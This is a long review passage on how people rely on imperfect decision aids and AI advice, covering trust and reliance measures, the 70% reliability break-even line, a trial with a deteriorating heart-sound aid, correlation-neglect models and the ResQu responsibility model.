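Researchers have often used questionnaires about trust instead of measuring behaviour. An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows how this can mislead. They asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an aid's verdict. For about half the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict. The aid was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose a set on which it was right only half the time.

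Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without it and 4.40 with it. A researcher who had only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting made no difference.

Schemmer and colleagues also argue that the highlighting did more than make people follow the aid more often, because relative self-reliance was almost the same without highlighting (71.9%) as with it (69.5%). The experiment was too small to support this, because its results are also compatible with a fall in self-reliance of about ten points, which would be as large as the rise in AI reliance.

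Trust is an attitude to the whole system, while reliance is what someone does in a particular case. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, time pressure and a person's confidence in their own judgment can also change reliance without changing trust.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that questionnaires are not enough either. Someone may report high trust in a system only because it tends to agree with them, and the rating does not show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

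Measures of behaviour are better, but researchers have not agreed on which to use. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the studies compared only the final decision with the advice, and ten used the two rates from Schemmer's team. The other two asked whether the technology's dominance over the user was helpful or harmful. These approaches can give different results for the same person. The first doctor received wrong advice 20 times and agreed with it in 13 of her final decisions, so comparing only final decisions with the advice gives 65% overreliance. The method of Schemmer and colleagues gives 7 out of 14, or 50%, because it leaves out the six cases in which she was already wrong before the advice. She would therefore exceed a 60% limit on overreliance under the first method but not the second.

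Researchers also use conflicting terms for the same outcome. When correct AI advice leads a person to change a wrong judgment to the right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, but the term in the scheme built around dominance is "beneficial over-reliance".

Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22 studies, often doing tasks unrelated to their expertise, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis warn that results from such settings may not carry over to people doing their own jobs.

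### What these measures require

All these measures of appropriate reliance require a known right answer. An experimenter can supply one, but a hospital may learn it only years later, or only for the patients it chose to investigate further. The measures come mostly from tasks such as classification, and Raees and Papangelis note that text from generative AI often has no single correct version to compare it with. When a decision depends on preferences rather than facts, nobody can calculate these rates.

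The equation from Schoeffer and colleagues requires only the advice, the final decision and the correct answer. To calculate relative AI reliance or self-reliance, or to separate influence from agreement, researchers also need the person's own judgment without the advice. In 20 of the 22 reviewed studies, they got it by asking for an answer before showing the advice. In ordinary work, people often see the advice from the start.

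Two reanalyses suggest that asking for that first answer changes what people do next, perhaps because they become attached to it. Schoeffer and colleagues examined an experiment on classifying everyday images. People who answered before seeing the advice accepted less of it and gave less accurate final answers than people who saw it immediately. Guo and colleagues examined an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction first followed the aid at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

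A self-reliance rate from a study that asks for a first answer may therefore be wrong for a clinic where the advice is already on the screen. Researchers can weaken participants' attachment to their first answer by leaving weeks between the two judgments, as the pathology study did, but then they also need an unaided comparison group, which that study lacked.

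## Do people follow a worse aid less? The 70 percent line and the heart-sound trial

The figures from the cockpit experiment implied that the students' monitor would stop helping once it failed on about one event in five, but they came from a single level of reliability. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled experiments on many different aids and put the general break-even point at a reliability of about 70%. Below that, people tended to do worse with an aid than without one. This is the best-known numerical threshold in the field.

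The 70% line concerns how well people perform with an aid, not how readily they follow it. A person can keep following an aid that no longer helps, or ignore one that would help.

### Where the 70% comes from

In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain how Wickens and Dixon reached their figure. The pooled studies all tested aids that tell a person whether something is the case, such as whether a gauge shows a fault. Each study compared people with no aid to people with an imperfect one. The participants could see all the evidence available to the aid and knew from training or instructions that it made mistakes. Reliability meant the share of all cases in which the aid was right.

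Sixteen studies met these conditions and supplied 35 comparisons. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few scored +2 or −2, for example when one aid did significantly worse than another that was itself significantly worse than no aid. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes the same synthesis as covering 22 studies, with an interval from 65% to 75%.

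A score based on statistical significance depends partly on how many people took part, so a large benefit in a small study could count as zero. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with effect sizes, which express the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They kept nine of the 16 studies and added three. Most of the studies they dropped had no usable comparison between a particular aid and no aid. Their best-fitting line was:

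effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but this is only a partial test on new data because three quarters of the studies were the same. The uncertainty was also much greater. When Rein and colleagues refitted the line to a million random resamples of their 34 comparisons, the 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%. That range includes 50%, so it is unclear from this evidence whether an aid that is right half the time would help or harm.

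Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the results. Among aids that were right 60% to 67% of the time, the effects ranged from a loss of 2.4 standard deviations to a gain of 3.2.

### The part played by workload

Only two of the 12 studies in the FAA analysis found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies, the data would have no crossing point.

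In both studies, people had several tasks to do at once, and the harm appeared in tasks that were not their first priority. No single-task comparison showed harm, even with an aid that was right only 67% of the time. The 70% line therefore seems to apply mainly to people who must divide their attention. The pooled studies give little reason to expect the same break-even point for a pathologist who studies one image at a time.

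Onnasch and colleagues describe how a poor aid can harm someone who is busy. In several experiments by Dixon's group, the aid failed to announce many events, so people watched the gauges themselves. This kept up their performance on the task the aid was supposed to support, but they watched more than they needed to and did worse on their other tasks than people who had no aid.

Onnasch's own experiment tested this with 65 engineering students, who had to monitor engine gauges while doing two other tasks. One group had no alarm. The other four had alarms that announced 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the faults and never gave a false alarm. All four groups monitored the gauges better than the group without an alarm, and the group with the best alarm did best. But the group with the worst alarm needed more attention to achieve its improvement and did worse on another task.

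This result fits the general pattern but is a weak test of the 70% line, because an alarm with 68.75% reliability is only just below the line and well inside the original confidence interval. Onnasch and colleagues also calculated reliability from the faults alone, whereas Wickens and Dixon included the times when nothing was wrong and the aid correctly stayed silent. By Wickens and Dixon's definition, all of these alarms would have had a higher reliability than the percentages given here.

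### Seventy percent of what?

Whether an aid passes can depend on how reliability is defined. The FAA wanted to know whether its Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close, was accurate enough to show on more of their screens. Rein and colleagues found that its reliability was above their 39% to 72% interval if they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had rightly left alone, and below the interval if they counted none of them.

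When real problems are rare, reliability is a poor measure of whether an aid finds them. In one study in the FAA analysis, the aid was 95% reliable but detected only 40% of the events it was meant to catch. Breast screening is a more extreme case. The Swedish trial found about six cancers per 1,000 women, so software that never marked anything would be right more than 99% of the time and easily pass a 70% test.

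### People do adjust, but not by the right amount

On average, people follow a worse aid less. Schuler and Yang's *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* pooled eight sources in which people followed or rejected an aid without checking the evidence themselves. When alarms were genuine ten percentage points more often, people followed them about eight points more often. When the aid's silence was correct ten points more often, people accepted it about nine points more often.

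Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, extended the analysis to 22 studies and included people who could check. As aids improved, people checked less often and followed without checking more often. The two trends cross when about 70% of alarms are genuine, and near 60% for silence. Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's figure and concludes that people check when they ought to.

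The match is probably a coincidence. The point where checking becomes as common as following blindly need not be the point where an aid stops improving performance, which is what the older line marks. The data on checking are also thin, coming from only three articles for alarms and two for silence.

An average can also hide large differences between people. Schuler describes experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which most participants who could not check an alarm either followed at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. An average of 60% could therefore come from a group in which hardly anyone follows 60%. Other people come closer to matching the aid's accuracy, following about 70% of alarms when 70% are true. If they cannot tell true alarms from false ones, they respond correctly to 58% of alarms (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if they always followed.

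People often rely too little on very good aids. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested an aid that displayed its level of certainty and could be right about 93% of the time if its errors were evenly balanced. The decisions people made with it were barely better than the least efficient ways of combining two opinions would produce. Pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently.

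People may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe drew this conclusion from earlier studies.

Improving an aid can also make people worse at catching the mistakes it still makes. Onnasch and colleagues cite an experiment by Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo with monitoring systems that were 87%, 98% and 99.7% reliable. People using the most reliable systems caught fewer of the failures that the system missed. Wickens and Dixon's synthesis suggests that a better aid can still raise the total number of problems caught, because it leaves fewer for the person to find. But an improvement in the aid alone doesn't show that the person checking it has become a better safeguard.

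### Misses and false alarms

Two aids with 70% reliability can fail in opposite ways. One may miss problems, which can lead to omission errors, while the other may raise false alarms, which can lead to commission errors. Researchers who study warnings call acting on an alert *compliance* and not acting when there is no alert *reliance*. This meaning of reliance is narrower than the one used in the formulas for appropriate reliance.

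Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 people an aid for avoiding collisions between simulated drones. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a set of slides by co-author Yamani (2025), shows that the researchers compared a perfect aid with aids that were 70% reliable, some prone to misses and others to false alarms. In ordinary use, a false alarm is more noticeable than a miss, so people may react to it more strongly. To prevent this, they made both kinds of error equally noticeable.

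Misses and false alarms reduced trust by a similar amount but affected behaviour differently. People acted on more of the alerts when the aid was prone to misses, and accepted the absence of an alert more often when it was prone to false alarms. Neither the aid's reliability nor a trust questionnaire would have predicted which of these people would do.

Part of this pattern may result from the measures themselves, because Yamani defines both as agreement with the aid. Someone who watched the drones and ignored the aid would also agree with fewer of its alerts if more of them were false. Schuler warns about this problem with agreement rates in general. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how often people disagree with each kind of aid than of what they learn from its errors. Yamani also describes error rates of around 30% as unrealistically high.

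Schuler cites another experiment, by Nicole Gérard and Manzey, which avoids the arithmetic because it measured how often people followed an aid without checking. When the share of alarms that were genuine fell from 90% to 70%, people blindly followed about 25% fewer alarms. They also blindly accepted about 25% fewer silences when the share of silences that were correct fell from 98% to 93%. In Schuler's pooled data, by contrast, following without checking was about equally sensitive to false alarms and misses.

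Studies also disagree about which kind of error does more damage to performance:

| Aid's reliability | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Simulated flight (in the FAA analysis) | False alarms did much more harm than misses |
| 75% | Spotting air traffic conflicts while steering (Wickens and Colcombe) | Four false alarms for each miss gave better results than equal numbers |
| 95% | Simulated baggage screening | No evidence that false alarms did more harm than misses |

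The baggage result comes from *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia. In the conflict-spotting study, the aid made 20 errors in every 80 cases under both mixes, so only the kind of error changed. But the two mixes were tested in separate experiments, which weakens the comparison. A rule based on reliability alone would treat the two mixes as equally good, and these results suggest that they often are not. The results don't support a general claim that either kind of error is worse.

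### An aid that gets worse during use

In most of these experiments, each aid had a fixed reliability, but in a clinic an aid may work well at first and then deteriorate. The randomised trial *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) simulated this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds. Neely (2026) reports the trial's main results in a commentary, *A human in the loop is not a control*.

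The aid's reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50%, and 0%. The physicians' accuracy with the aid fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the aid had got worse. When asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said that it had.

The physicians' acceptance rate fell by at least 29 percentage points between the start and the last block, though these figures might suggest that it held steady. At the start, the physicians scored nine points lower than the aid alone, which by Schoeffer and colleagues' equation puts their acceptance rate between 71% and 91%. In the last block, all the advice was wrong, so every correct answer meant overriding it, and the acceptance rate was at most 42%.

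This drop does not show that the physicians had adapted to the aid. A physician who never looks at the advice and gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right would agree with the aid on about 74% of questions if it is right 90% of the time, and on 20% if it is always wrong. Her acceptance rate would fall by 54 points without any change in her behaviour. Only the real physicians' unaided judgments of the same recordings could show whether they relied on the aid less as it failed.

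The physicians' falling accuracy more strongly suggests that the aid influenced them. A physician who ignored it should have done equally well throughout, as long as she stayed alert and the recordings did not become harder. But there are reasons to doubt both.

The aid's reliability fell steadily, so the physicians got the worst advice when they had been working longest. By then, tiredness could have lowered their accuracy or practice could have raised it. The mostly good advice earlier may also have made them more willing to accept bad advice than if the aid had been poor from the start. This order suits a study of whether people notice a decline, but to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of time, researchers would need another group whose aid stayed at 90% to the end.

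The last block also changed the task. According to Neely, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. This may have confused some physicians into answering wrongly, whatever the aid advised. The 58% figure therefore cannot be attributed to the 0% reliable aid alone, and it should not be used as a reference point for a curve of joint accuracy against reliability.

About 38% of the participants were still in training, which could make accuracy fall more steeply than it would among specialists. But every block included trainees, so their presence alone cannot explain the decline. Moderate experience does not offer much protection either. Sánchez reports that in Dratsch's mammography experiment, moderately experienced radiologists rated 81.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, not much better than the beginners.

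Few physicians noticed the aid's decline, which is harder to explain away. The imaginary physician who is right 80% of the time would have disagreed with the aid on about a quarter of cases at first and on four fifths by the end. A physician forming her own judgments therefore had a strong sign that something had changed, even without being told the correct answers. Those who missed it may have relied on the aid too much to see the disagreement, or may have blamed their own hearing or the odd cues.

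The exact shares are less certain. With 48 participants, the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% runs from about 25% to 52%. A direct question can also prompt people to report a decline they had not noticed, and a comparison group whose aid stayed the same would have shown how many people do this. But some participants may have noticed the decline and not mentioned it until asked.

### Judging before seeing the advice

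If people rely on an aid because they see its answer first, one remedy is to make them commit to their own answer before seeing it, a kind of intervention psychologists call *cognitive forcing*. In the heart-sound trial, one group committed to an answer first, while another saw the advice first.

Judging first did not improve performance. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The order of the blocks cannot explain this gap, since both groups went through the same decline.

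The direction of the 13-point gap is surprising, because people who answered first in the image-classification experiment accepted less of the advice, which should help when all the advice is wrong. The mismatched cues may have led many physicians to a poor first answer, which they then kept. The gap could also be due to chance, because with 48 people split between two groups, a few weak performers could account for much of it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it gives hospitals no reason to rely on judging first to protect against a failing aid.

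The aid's accuracy is thus a reasonable guide when deciding whether to introduce it. More accurate aids generally produced better joint results, but the break-even point is too uncertain, and too dependent on workload, for 70% to serve as a general limit. Accuracy is a poor predictor of whether reviewers will notice when an aid fails. In the heart-sound trial, the aid went from nearly always right to always wrong, and most of the physicians still did not report a decline when asked.

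## A model that computes when advice makes people worse

In the FAA's reanalysis of the 70% line, an aid's reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much it helped. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, suggest that it may also matter how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. They use this share and the skill of both the person and the AI to calculate when advice helps, when it does harm, and when the AI would do better alone.

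### What advice adds to what a person knows

The model assigns each possible error a *loss*, a number for how bad the error is. The value of a piece of information is the most it could reduce expected loss, compared with the best decision someone could make without it. This value is never negative, because a perfect decision-maker can ignore the information.

The *marginal value* of advice is the further reduction in loss that it makes possible for someone who already knows something. If H is the person's own information and A is the AI's advice, then:

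v(A|H) = v(A,H) − v(H)

Here v(A,H) is the value of having both, and v(H) is the value of the person's information alone.

Advice can be worth much more to such a person than it is by itself. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, using unrelated evidence. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, but two flags mean 83%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither flag alone would lead to treatment, so each is worthless without the other.

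Advice can also be worth much less. A very accurate AI may add almost nothing to what an expert knows if both use the same features of an X-ray. Benchmark scores reflect v(A), the value of the AI's output alone, so they are a poor guide to how much it would help her.

The marginal value also assumes that the person uses the advice perfectly. Amin and colleagues prove that for real people:

reduction in expected loss = marginal value of the advice − penalty for misusing it

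The penalty is a person's extra loss compared with that of someone who combines the same information perfectly. Advice therefore makes people worse exactly when the penalty exceeds the marginal value. If loss is squared error, the penalty equals the average squared gap between the person's answer and the ideal answer.

This equation holds however people behave, so no experiment could refute it. To predict harm, Amin and colleagues have to assume that people misuse advice in a particular way.

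### Counting the same test twice

They assume *correlation neglect*, which is treating advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts the person already has.

Suppose a patient has even odds of being sick. A test comes back with a result that is four times as likely in sick people as in healthy ones, which raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI that has seen only this test then reports that the patient is probably sick. The report adds no new information, so the probability is still 80%. A doctor who treats the report as a second test multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If the treatment requires 90% certainty, she now wrongly gives it.

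Requiring a 90% probability of illness before treating makes sense if treating a healthy patient is nine times as bad as leaving a sick one untreated. Among 100 patients with this test result, 80 are sick and 20 are healthy. Treating none causes 80 units of harm, and treating all causes 20 × 9 = 180. The advice had no marginal value, so the whole increase of 100 units is the penalty for misusing it.

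If the AI had used a different but equally informative test, 94% would have been correct and the treatment would have been justified. The AI would be equally accurate with either test.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which many people double-counted in this way. On a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the overlap between signals) to 1 (ignoring it), the median was 0.68 in the main experiment and 0.00 in a simpler version of the task. People therefore seem to double-count more when the task is more complicated, and a hospital could simplify the task by redesigning the screen.

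### Three regimes

To measure overlap, Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of small, equally informative pieces of evidence. The person has some of them and the AI has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person also has. If the AI uses ten facts and a doctor knows six of them, the overlap is 60%.

The task is to estimate a quantity, and loss is squared error. Each source has a *precision*, which behaves like a count of equally good measurements. Let p be the precision of the background knowledge that everyone shares, h that of the person's own evidence, and a that of the AI's. A person with complete correlation neglect combines all three as if they were separate, and her expected loss is:

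1/(p + h + a) + 2λa/(p + h + a)²

The first term is what her loss would be if the sources really were separate, and the second is the cost of the overlap. Without the AI her loss is 1/(p + h), and the AI's alone is 1/(p + a). Comparing these expressions gives two thresholds:

- **Impairment:** if the overlap is above 50%, advice makes her worse when a is below (p + h)(2λ − 1). If it is below 50%, even a very weak AI helps.
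- **Automation:** the AI alone does better than the person with its advice when a is above [h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ.

If the overlap is above ½ + h/(2(p + h)), the person with the AI is never the best choice. The best choice then switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone when the AI becomes more precise than she is.

Suppose that the background knowledge and the person's own evidence are worth ten measurements each, which puts this limit at 75%. The best choice then depends on how many measurements the AI's evidence is worth:

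| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | Up to 17.1 | Above 17.1 |
| 60% | Below 4 | 4 to 12.1 | Above 12.1 |
| 80% | Below 10 | Never | Above 10 |

An AI equivalent to eight measurements reduces the person's expected loss by 12% at 40% overlap but increases it by 4% at 80% overlap. In this model, therefore, the two accuracies alone don't determine whether advice will help, and no single level of reliability is a general break-even point.

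### Why a better AI eventually wins

Amin and colleagues argue that an AI improves by drawing more evidence from the same pool, so the share of its evidence that the person also has stays roughly constant while the amount grows. At 60% overlap, an AI worth about 16.7 measurements has all ten of hers. She should then copy its answer, but if she has correlation neglect, she still mixes in her own measurements, counts them twice and does worse than the AI. The AI alone becomes the better choice at 12.1 measurements, when she still has a little evidence that it lacks, because double-counting reduces her accuracy more than that extra evidence improves it.

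A person who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because she could copy it whenever she had nothing to add, and she would do better if she knew anything relevant that the AI did not. In the model, the case for removing her therefore depends entirely on her misusing the advice and never learning to use it well. The model does not include the time she spends, which could favour using the AI alone even if she used the advice perfectly.

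### Radiologists who trusted the AI too little and were still misled

The main evidence for correlation neglect among professionals using AI comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays from 324 past cases. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities for each abnormality and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

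The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Showing participants its predictions moved their probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Showing them the clinical history did improve accuracy, reducing the average distance from the experts' verdict by 4%. The AI's predictions helped when they ruled out an abnormality with high confidence and did harm when they were uncertain.

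To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared three models of how radiologists revised their beliefs, using data from radiologists who had judged the same cases with and without the AI. In the best-fitting model, radiologists entirely ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88, where 1 is full weight.

Someone who gives advice too little weight can still move in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality is present in 10% of patients, and for a certain image a radiologist estimates its probability at 60% and the AI at 30%. If the AI reads the image as well as she does, its lower estimate is a reason to doubt her own. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so if she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, it seems to support her suspicion. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would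 raise her estimate to about 67%. The real radiologists also tended to raise their estimates when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, whereas ideal use of the evidence would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the readings by what neglecting the overlap should do to them:

| Predicted effect of neglecting the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the experts' verdict |
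|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

The gains and losses almost exactly cancel, which explains how an accurate AI could influence radiologists without helping them on average. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy would assign most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

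This is good evidence that radiologists combine evidence badly, but weaker support for the exact rule they follow. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister the comparison of models, and the best of the three models may still be wrong. The participants had also practiced with this AI on only 50 examples, and might learn to use it better.

### What happens when people discount the advice

The February model assumes that people ignore the overlap but otherwise give the AI's evidence full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it about a quarter of that weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, adapts the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds a weight for trust. If someone starting from even odds ignores the overlap and gives the AI's evidence a weight of t relative to her own, advice can harm her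 only when the overlap exceeds 1 − t/2.

With full weight, this cutoff is 50%, as before. The radiologists' relative weight was about 0.3 (0.26/0.88), which would raise the cutoff to about 85%. That figure is illustrative, because the abnormalities did not start from even odds. But it suggests that the original 50% cutoff overstates how easily advice does harm, and that urging such people to trust an AI more could make their decisions worse when the overlap is high.

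In the February model, the person with the AI is never the best choice once the overlap passes a certain limit. In the version for yes-or-no decisions, the person with the AI does best over some range of AI skill unless the overlap is 100%. A hospital should therefore be cautious about using the February formula to rule out joint decisions above a certain overlap.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions first alone and then with one of two AI models. They analysed 2,199 answers from 315 people. Overall accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. People using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. People using Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller and weaker model, scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

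The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting can hardly explain why people did worse than GPT-4o. Distrust is a more likely reason. Participants gave the AI's evidence about 29% of its ideal weight and followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule that used only their stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real participants. Participants could read the AI's reasoning and judge whether it made sense. The model leaves this out because it treats advice as a single number.

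These data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but the overlap was too small to show how much they allowed for it. The experiment was also a weak test of the impairment threshold, because both AIs were far from the region where the model predicts that advice does harm. Kong and colleagues sorted the AIs into regimes by comparing the observed accuracies, which does not show that the thresholds can forecast a result.

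*Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) found that people overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalued weakly correlated ones, which casts doubt on any fixed rule of correlation neglect. An estimate from a task with little overlap, such as ChatBench, may therefore not apply to two readings of the same X-ray.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) poses a larger challenge. In the study, 377 people gave the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI called the person "more likely" over or under 21. On average, people who already put the probability above about 62% hardly changed their answers when the AI said "over". People changed their answers most when the AI contradicted a confident judgment. The updating rule from the radiology study predicts the opposite, with small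 changes for confident people and larger ones for the unsure. It also predicted the 60,252 pairs of answers less accurately than two rival rules.

If doctors behaved like these participants, the doctor in the treatment example would stay near 80% when the AI agreed with her, without double-counting. However, the AI in this experiment gave only a verdict, while the radiologists' AI gave a probability, so the two groups may have reacted to different things. Fewer than half of the participants tended to stop adjusting their estimates once the AI confirmed their view, so a rule based on the average would misdescribe many of them.

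### Measuring overlap, and how the model could fail

A hospital that wanted to use these thresholds would need to know the overlap accurately, because small errors in it can change the thresholds. In the example with ten measurements each, the impairment threshold is two measurements at 55% overlap, four at 60% and six at 65%.

Nobody can list all the evidence a doctor uses, and access to the same data does not establish how much evidence she and the AI share. Participants in the studies behind the 70% line could see all the evidence available to the aid. If that meant complete overlap, the model would predict harm from any aid less accurate than the person, but no single-task comparison in the FAA's analysis showed harm. Amin and colleagues could reply that two observers of the same screen notice different things, but then the overlap has to be estimated from the observers' answers.

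Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap from answers, by checking how much the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy rose and fell together across questions. Like the measures of appropriate reliance, this requires the correct answers and each person's unaided judgment. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. It also differed between the two AIs, contrary to the simple assumption that the share is constant. A hospital would therefore have to measure it again after each major update of its AI.

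*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) gets around the problem by defining a measure of how much AI predictions could improve on the decisions people already make. Researchers can estimate it from data without knowing what information people had in mind. It is easier to estimate than v(A|H), but it can be higher, because a person's decision may not reflect everything she knows.

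An experiment could still test the model by controlling the evidence. Researchers could give participants some of a patient's test results and build an AI from a chosen mixture of those results and others, then vary the overlap while keeping the AI's accuracy constant. Even ideal decision-makers gain less from redundant advice, so a fall in joint accuracy as overlap rose would prove little by itself. The model's distinctive prediction is that a weak AI with high overlap makes people less accurate than they are alone, while a stronger AI with the same overlap helps them. If the weak AI did no harm, the assumption of correlation neglect would be wrong for that task. The harm should also disappear if the screen shows which test results the AI used and people allow for the repetition. If it remains even then, it must have another cause.

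Even if the model passed these tests, it would show only which arrangement has the lowest expected loss. Based only on accuracy, it assigns the whole decision to the doctor when the AI is weak and redundant, and removes her when the AI is strong enough. A patient may want a person to decide for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A hospital could add a penalty to the loss for removing the doctor, but the model provides no way to determine how large it should be.

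## A model that computes the human's share in a decision

Amin and colleagues calculate which arrangement of person and AI has the lowest expected loss. The Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, uses similar information about skill to calculate how much the person influences the outcome. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, first applied it to autonomous weapons, which governments often promise to keep under human control. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) argues that this promise can be meaningless, because an operator may make the final decision and still have hardly any effect on what the weapon does.

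### Measuring a decision in bits

The model uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. Its unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A decision that goes each way half the time also has one bit. A decision that goes the same way 99 times in 100 has only 0.08 bits, because an observer could nearly always guess it. If p is the probability of each possible outcome, the entropy is:

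H = −Σ p log₂ p

Now suppose the observer sees the machine's output before guessing the person's decision. If the person always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains. If the decisions have no connection with the outputs, the observer is as uncertain as before. Douer and Meyer define the person's share as the fraction of the uncertainty that remains:

share = H(decision, once the machine's outputs are known) / H(decision)

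If a decision goes each way half the time, the denominator is one bit. When a reviewer follows the machine 90% of the time for each of its two answers, the remaining entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, so her share is 0.47. If she follows it 99% of the time, her share is about 0.08.

Calculating the share requires only a log of the machine's outputs and the final decisions, not the correct answers. In this balanced example, the share is the acceptance rate on a different scale, but it is more informative than the acceptance rate when one answer is rare. Suppose an aid flags 3% of mammograms, and a reader who ignores it recalls a random 3% of the women. They will agree on about 94% of cases by chance, but the reader's share is 1.

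### Predicting the share from skill

Douer and Meyer predict the human's share using signal detection theory, which describes how well a person or machine can tell a signal, such as a defective part, from noise, such as an intact one. The detector gets a reading from each case. Readings are higher on average for signals than for noise, but the two ranges overlap. The detector's *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A detector that is equally accurate on signals and noise is right 69% of the time with a d′ of 1 and 87% of the time with a d′ of 2.3.

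A detector also needs a cutoff, the reading above which it classifies a case as a signal. A person aided by a machine should use two cutoffs. She should accept weaker evidence of her own when the machine has flagged a case, because a signal is then more likely, and require stronger evidence when it has not. The better the machine, the further apart her two cutoffs should be, until almost nothing she sees would justify overruling it.

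Suppose that 40% of parts are defective and that missing a defect loses twice as many points as rejecting an intact part. Working alone, the person is right 69% of the time and the machine 87%. Douer and Meyer's method gives an ideal person a share of 0.12, which means she would overrule the machine in only about 1.6% of cases. She would raise the accuracy of the decisions from 87.5% to about 87.8%.

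Douer and Meyer prove that the ideal human share falls as the machine's sensitivity (d′) rises, and approaches zero when the machine is far more sensitive than the person. In their main numerical example, the share is below 0.2 once the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's.

This is the strongest version of the idea that accuracy explains loss of agency. A fully attentive and rational person would lose nearly all her influence simply because the machine is more accurate, even if the interface were well designed and she were under no pressure.

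The proof assumes that the person knows the machine's error rates and weighs the two kinds of error as its designers did. It also assumes that she and the machine use unrelated evidence. If they shared some evidence, she would have even less reason to overrule a better machine. The model treats the person's and the machine's abilities as constant, so it cannot give a single figure for an aid that deteriorates, like the one in the heart-sound trial.

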